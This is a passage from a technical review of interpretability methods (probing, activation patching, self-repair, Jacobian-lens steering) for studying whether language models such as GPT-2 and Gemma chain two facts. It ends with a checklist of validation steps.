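A readable bridge entity and a right answer don't prove that the model chained the two facts. Small models trained from scratch can show both while they are still memorising, and in one such study the answer appeared before the bridge entity. When the answer is wrong, a readable bridge entity narrows down the possible causes but doesn't explain the failure. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the bridge entity was readable equally often in right and wrong answers.

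A wrong answer with no readable bridge entity is the hardest combination to interpret. Asking the single-hop question tests whether the model can recall the first fact. To test the tool, a researcher can apply it at the same position to prompts where other evidence shows that the model uses a bridge entity. If the model recalls the fact and the tool finds the entity in those prompts, then finding none in the original prompt is reasonable evidence that the hop did not happen. A prompt that names the reef is a weaker check of the tool, because a model may represent a name given in the prompt differently from one it has inferred.

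### Recovering a reasoning tree from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for signs of multi-step reasoning in GPT-2's attention weights. They fine-tuned the pretrained model to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, for k from 1 to 8. They hypothesized that the model first picks out the k smallest numbers and then selects the largest of those. If k is 3 and the three smallest numbers are 4, 9 and 12, it would pick these out and answer 12. They represented this process as a tree whose leaves are the k smallest numbers and whose root is the answer.

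The probe uses only the last position's attention to each number, averaged over the heads in each layer. With 12 layers and 16 numbers, this gives 192 weights per list. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by comparing it with labelled examples, uses these weights to predict which numbers are among the k smallest and which of those is the answer. Hou and colleagues chose this simple classifier so that the probe would reveal what the model had computed instead of learning the task itself.

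They also measured how well the same probe did on a GPT-2 with random weights. If $F_{\text{model}}$ and $F_{\text{random}}$ are the classifier's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, the probing score is

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}.$$

Correcting for the random-weight baseline greatly lowers the pretrained model's result. When k is 2, the classifier picks the answer from the two smallest numbers with an F1 score of 78.7% in the pretrained model, but it scores 73.2% on random weights, so the probing score is only 5.5/26.8, or about 21%. After fine-tuning, the F1 score is 99.5% and the probing score is 98%.

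| | Pretrained GPT-2 | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 0% | 91.3% to 99.6% |
| Probing score, finding the k smallest numbers | 6% to 26% | 77% to 94% |
| Probing score, finding the answer among them | under 1% to 21% | 88% to 98% |

In the fine-tuned models, the score for finding the k smallest numbers was already high in the first few layers, while the score for finding the answer stayed low until layer 10. The hypothesis predicts this order.

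The answer is one of the numbers in the prompt, and the model probably copies it from there. If so, attention has to reach that number near the end of the pass, however the model chose it, so the late score may detect little more than the choice itself. The early attention to all k smallest numbers is better evidence of an intermediate step, because copying the answer does not require it.

Pretrained GPT-2's score of 0% is weak evidence that it can't do the task, because the prompt apparently contains only the list, without a question to indicate which number to output. Its low probing scores show that the tree isn't there by default and that the probe doesn't find one in every network, but they don't show that GPT-2 started the computation and failed at a particular step.

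Hou and colleagues then removed attention heads to test whether the models use what the probe detects. They ordered the heads by entropy, which is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few targets. Some heads concentrate on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, and others on particular positions in the list. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10% of heads most focused on rank, but hardly changed when they removed the 40% most focused on position. When k was 1, accuracy stayed high even after they removed the 90% most focused on position.

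The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the models follow the reasoning tree. It selected heads by entropy, not by their contribution to the probing score. Any method of finding the k-th smallest number also needs heads that respond to size, so removing those heads would damage a one-step method as well.

The task is also very different from a two-hop question. Every tree has a single step, with no bridge entity to retrieve and then look up. A separate model is fine-tuned for each rank k, so no model has to get k from the prompt. Averaging over heads hides any differences in what individual heads do.

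In a harder version, with lists of 64 numbers and k as high as 32, accuracy fell gradually from nearly 100% to about 15%. The probe score for finding the k smallest numbers stayed above 30%, but the score for finding the answer reached zero at a k of about 20. Hou and colleagues infer that the second step fails first. That fits the upper right cell of the table, but the models still gave some correct answers when the probe could no longer detect the second step, so the probe was also missing something.

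The probe was also applied to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on short logic problems. Across random samples of the problems, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the score for ordering the relevant statements and at only 0.27 with the score for finding them. Easy problems could raise both the ordering score and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't establish that clearer trees cause better answers.

### Circuits for tasks GPT-2 can already do

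Researchers usually study tasks that a model performs well, because a failure gives them no working mechanism to trace. In GPT-2 small, these tend to be tasks it can solve from the prompt, without recalling facts. The most studied is indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) traced it to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the task. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

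A detailed account of this task shows that GPT-2 small can pass information through several stages. It does not show that the model does the same with stored facts, which it mostly fails to do. The account is also less complete, even for this task, than it first appeared.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink. Both names now appear twice, so a method that removes repeated names has none left to output. The model still scores "Mary" above "John". To test the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the signals on every path outside it with their average values. The table shows the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one.

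| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit relative to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain because of how the test works. The original study found no important path to the repetition-detecting heads from any word except the second "John", so the test averages away the signals they receive from all other words. This also hides the repetition of "Mary", and the circuit therefore always suppresses "John", as the correct answer requires.

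Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the whole model on the new prompts. These circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 more connections when Mary appears twice and 20 more when she appears three times. They describe this as strong generalisation. Part of the overlap comes from the method, because they started with the original circuit and restored missing paths. But they also searched every head in the model for new name movers and found no important ones. The original heads and connections therefore carry over to the new prompts better than the simple rule that went with them.

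Averages over many prompts can also hide failures. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one in about 1.3% of the roughly 9 million prompts that one set of the original templates can produce. The errors cluster around particular names. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the right name's average advantage is 0.02, compared with about 1.8 when Lisa gives it to someone else. The three-stage description does not explain this difference, so a circuit can account for average behavior and still leave failures unexplained.

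### Patches that create the effect they measure

Patching a whole internal state is imprecise because the state carries many kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch a single direction within it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can identify a direction that the model doesn't use.

They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

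$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ does the work. The unit $h_1$ contains the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches in the value from another input, $x'$, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden units and the output become

$$\Big(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\Big), \qquad y = (x'-x) + x = x'.$$

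The output changes exactly as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. The patch uses the information in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, creating a route the network never used.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands to 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the indirect-object task. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. Replacing all of the layer's hidden values increased the preference by 8%, though it should have reduced it at least as much as patching one direction did. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after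 replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the same search found a direction where patching reduced the preference by 141%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. Replacing the entire stream reduced the preference by 124%, and patching only the part of the direction that the name mover heads can read reduced it by 128%. A patch along a single direction can therefore be sound, and these comparisons help to distinguish sound patches from misleading ones.

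Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but implausible that the MLP does encode the order of the names, in two signals that normally cancel. They argue that such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network.

They found the same illusion when GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Patching one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's inert part or patched the whole layer. They also showed that ROME edits are approximately equivalent to patching a single direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. It can still help test chaining, because the model's answers to two-hop questions may follow from the new fact wherever the old one was stored.

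Most patching experiments on models trained from scratch, including those on arithmetic, replaced whole residual-stream states, so this illusion is unlikely to explain their results. Memory injection is more vulnerable to a related problem because it adds a vector at strengths the model may never produce on its own.

### Deletions that other parts make up for

Deleting a component can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important part look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when they replace the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text. They compared the loss of the head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the change in the final score:

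$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in many late heads across several model families, including GPT-2 small and medium. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

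Some of this requires no reaction from any other component. Before the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the size falls from $S$ to $S'$, this alone gives

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

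If the score is 10 and a head's direct effect is 0.5, removing the head leaves 9.5. Rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 then raises the score to 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough guide.

Deleting a component can also change what later components do. If a head raises a score by 1 and a later neuron that responds to it lowers the score by 0.7, deleting the head can remove both effects, and the score falls by only 0.3. In the indirect-object task, backup heads take over when researchers delete the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this to the weights of GPT-2 small. The output of the name movers normally keeps the backup heads from attending to the right name, so deleting the name movers lets them attend to it. The deletion also weakens other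 heads that normally lower that name's score.

On two-hop questions, a model can therefore keep its answer after a researcher deletes the head that carries the bridge entity, even though it normally relies on that head. How often this happens is unknown. Rushing and Nanda measured direct effects on the output, whereas a bridge entity acts mainly through later layers. They also report informally that self-repair doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some heads whose output other heads use.

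### Replacing Texas with California

A larger model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, provides a more convincing case. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied how this 34-layer model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The bridge entity is Texas and the answer is Austin. The study used the logit lens and a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies a state at layer $\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ before applying the output matrix. $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. The Jacobian lens can therefore detect information that a state passes on to later words, as well as the predicted next word.

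For US cities, the state was typically among the Jacobian lens's top five words at the city's name from layer 7 onward, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the first hop finishes 15 layers later than it does.

To test whether the model uses the state, they removed the part of the vector at "Dallas" that points toward Texas and added a larger amount in the direction of California:

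$$h' = h - (h\cdot d_{\text{Texas}})\,d_{\text{Texas}} + 4\,|h\cdot d_{\text{Texas}}|\,d_{\text{California}},$$

where each $d$ is a direction of length one from the Jacobian lens. At layer 21, this changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Similar swaps produced the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US cities and 98% of pairs from other countries, while random edits never did.

This is much stronger evidence than a rise in the probability of the original answer, because the model has to produce a specific different answer. All the questions ask for a capital, so an association between California and Sacramento could still contribute. But the results of swaps at the last word of the prompt make that explanation less likely. Texas is readable there from layer 23, yet replacing it with California made the model answer "California", and swaps at the last word produced the new capital in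 at most 8% of US pairs. Swapping in the direction for California is therefore not enough on its own to produce Sacramento, and the same bridge entity can be readable in two places while the model uses it in only one.

The results for other countries show why evidence that the model can use the country doesn't establish that it normally does. In 77% of these questions, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country did, which Zahedi and colleagues compare to a memorised link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country changed the answer almost every time. Either the order of the readings is misleading, or the model normally recalls the capital directly and the edit pushes it onto a route through the country. Erasing the country without replacing it would help to decide between these explanations. If the model still gave the original capital, it would probably have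 a direct link.

The study also found cases where a lens missed information in the model's state. When the task was to give a word's opposite, copying the whole state from another word's prompt changed the answer in 80% of cases, so the state carried the word's identity. But the Jacobian lens ranked formatting symbols above that word, and swaps along the lens's directions almost always failed.

The researchers ran their edits only on the questions the model answered correctly, which were 25 of the 46 US questions and 30 of the 51 others. In most of its errors, the model named the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa. It had evidently made the first hop and stopped there, but no edit tested why. The study also covers only one model and only entities with single-token names.

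### Checks for a claim about chaining

A sound claim that a model does or doesn't chain two facts needs most of the following checks:

1. Ask each single-hop question in several wordings, to confirm that the model knows both facts.
2. Compare each reading with the same reading in an untrained network, and with the reading for a wrong entity of the same type.
3. Before reporting that the bridge entity is absent, show that the tool can find it elsewhere, and try a second tool.
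4. Replace the bridge entity with another one and predict the new answer in advance. Vary the second relation, so that a general association with the new entity would often give a wrong answer.
5. If the patch changes only one direction, compare it with a patch of the whole state and remove any part of the direction that cannot affect the output.
6. Remove the bridge entity as well as replacing it. Use states from other prompts instead of zeros, which distort the size of the residual stream most, and remove likely backups at the same time.
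7. Choose layers and strengths on one set of questions and report results on another, including the questions the model gets wrong.

No published study of pretrained GPT-2's two-hop failures appears to have done all of this. One test of continuous thoughts comes close to the fourth check, but it changed the numbers in the question rather than the thoughts.

### From small models to large ones

The best argument for studying small models is that researchers can train them on known facts, repeat a run with one change and patch every layer, none of which outsiders can do with a commercial model. Some findings have also held up in larger models. Self-repair occurs in Llama 7B as well as in GPT-2 small. Models with billions of parameters, like small ones, have trouble using newly learned facts as second hops. Zahedi and colleagues found the route through Texas in Gemma, and they report that earlier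 work had found it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A mechanism found in a small model may not carry over to other models, even within one family. On the same indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 1.3% of cases, GPT-2 medium in 0.04% and GPT-2 large in 0.06%. A larger model also stores more facts, may store them in more layers and has more memorised answers to fall back on. Readings from Gemma suggest that it uses different routes for US cities and for cities elsewhere, although the questions have the same form. If the route can vary within one model, a route found in GPT-2 is only a hypothesis about how another model works.

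Evidence about the tools carries over from small models to larger ones more safely than evidence about the mechanisms. A patch that creates a new pathway in GPT-2 small is enough to show that patching can mislead, and larger MLP layers that compress their hidden values also have inert directions. However, a tool's success in a small model doesn't show that it will work in a large one. A lens that reliably reads the bridge entity in a small model may miss it in a large one, so a failure to find it there needs a separate check.
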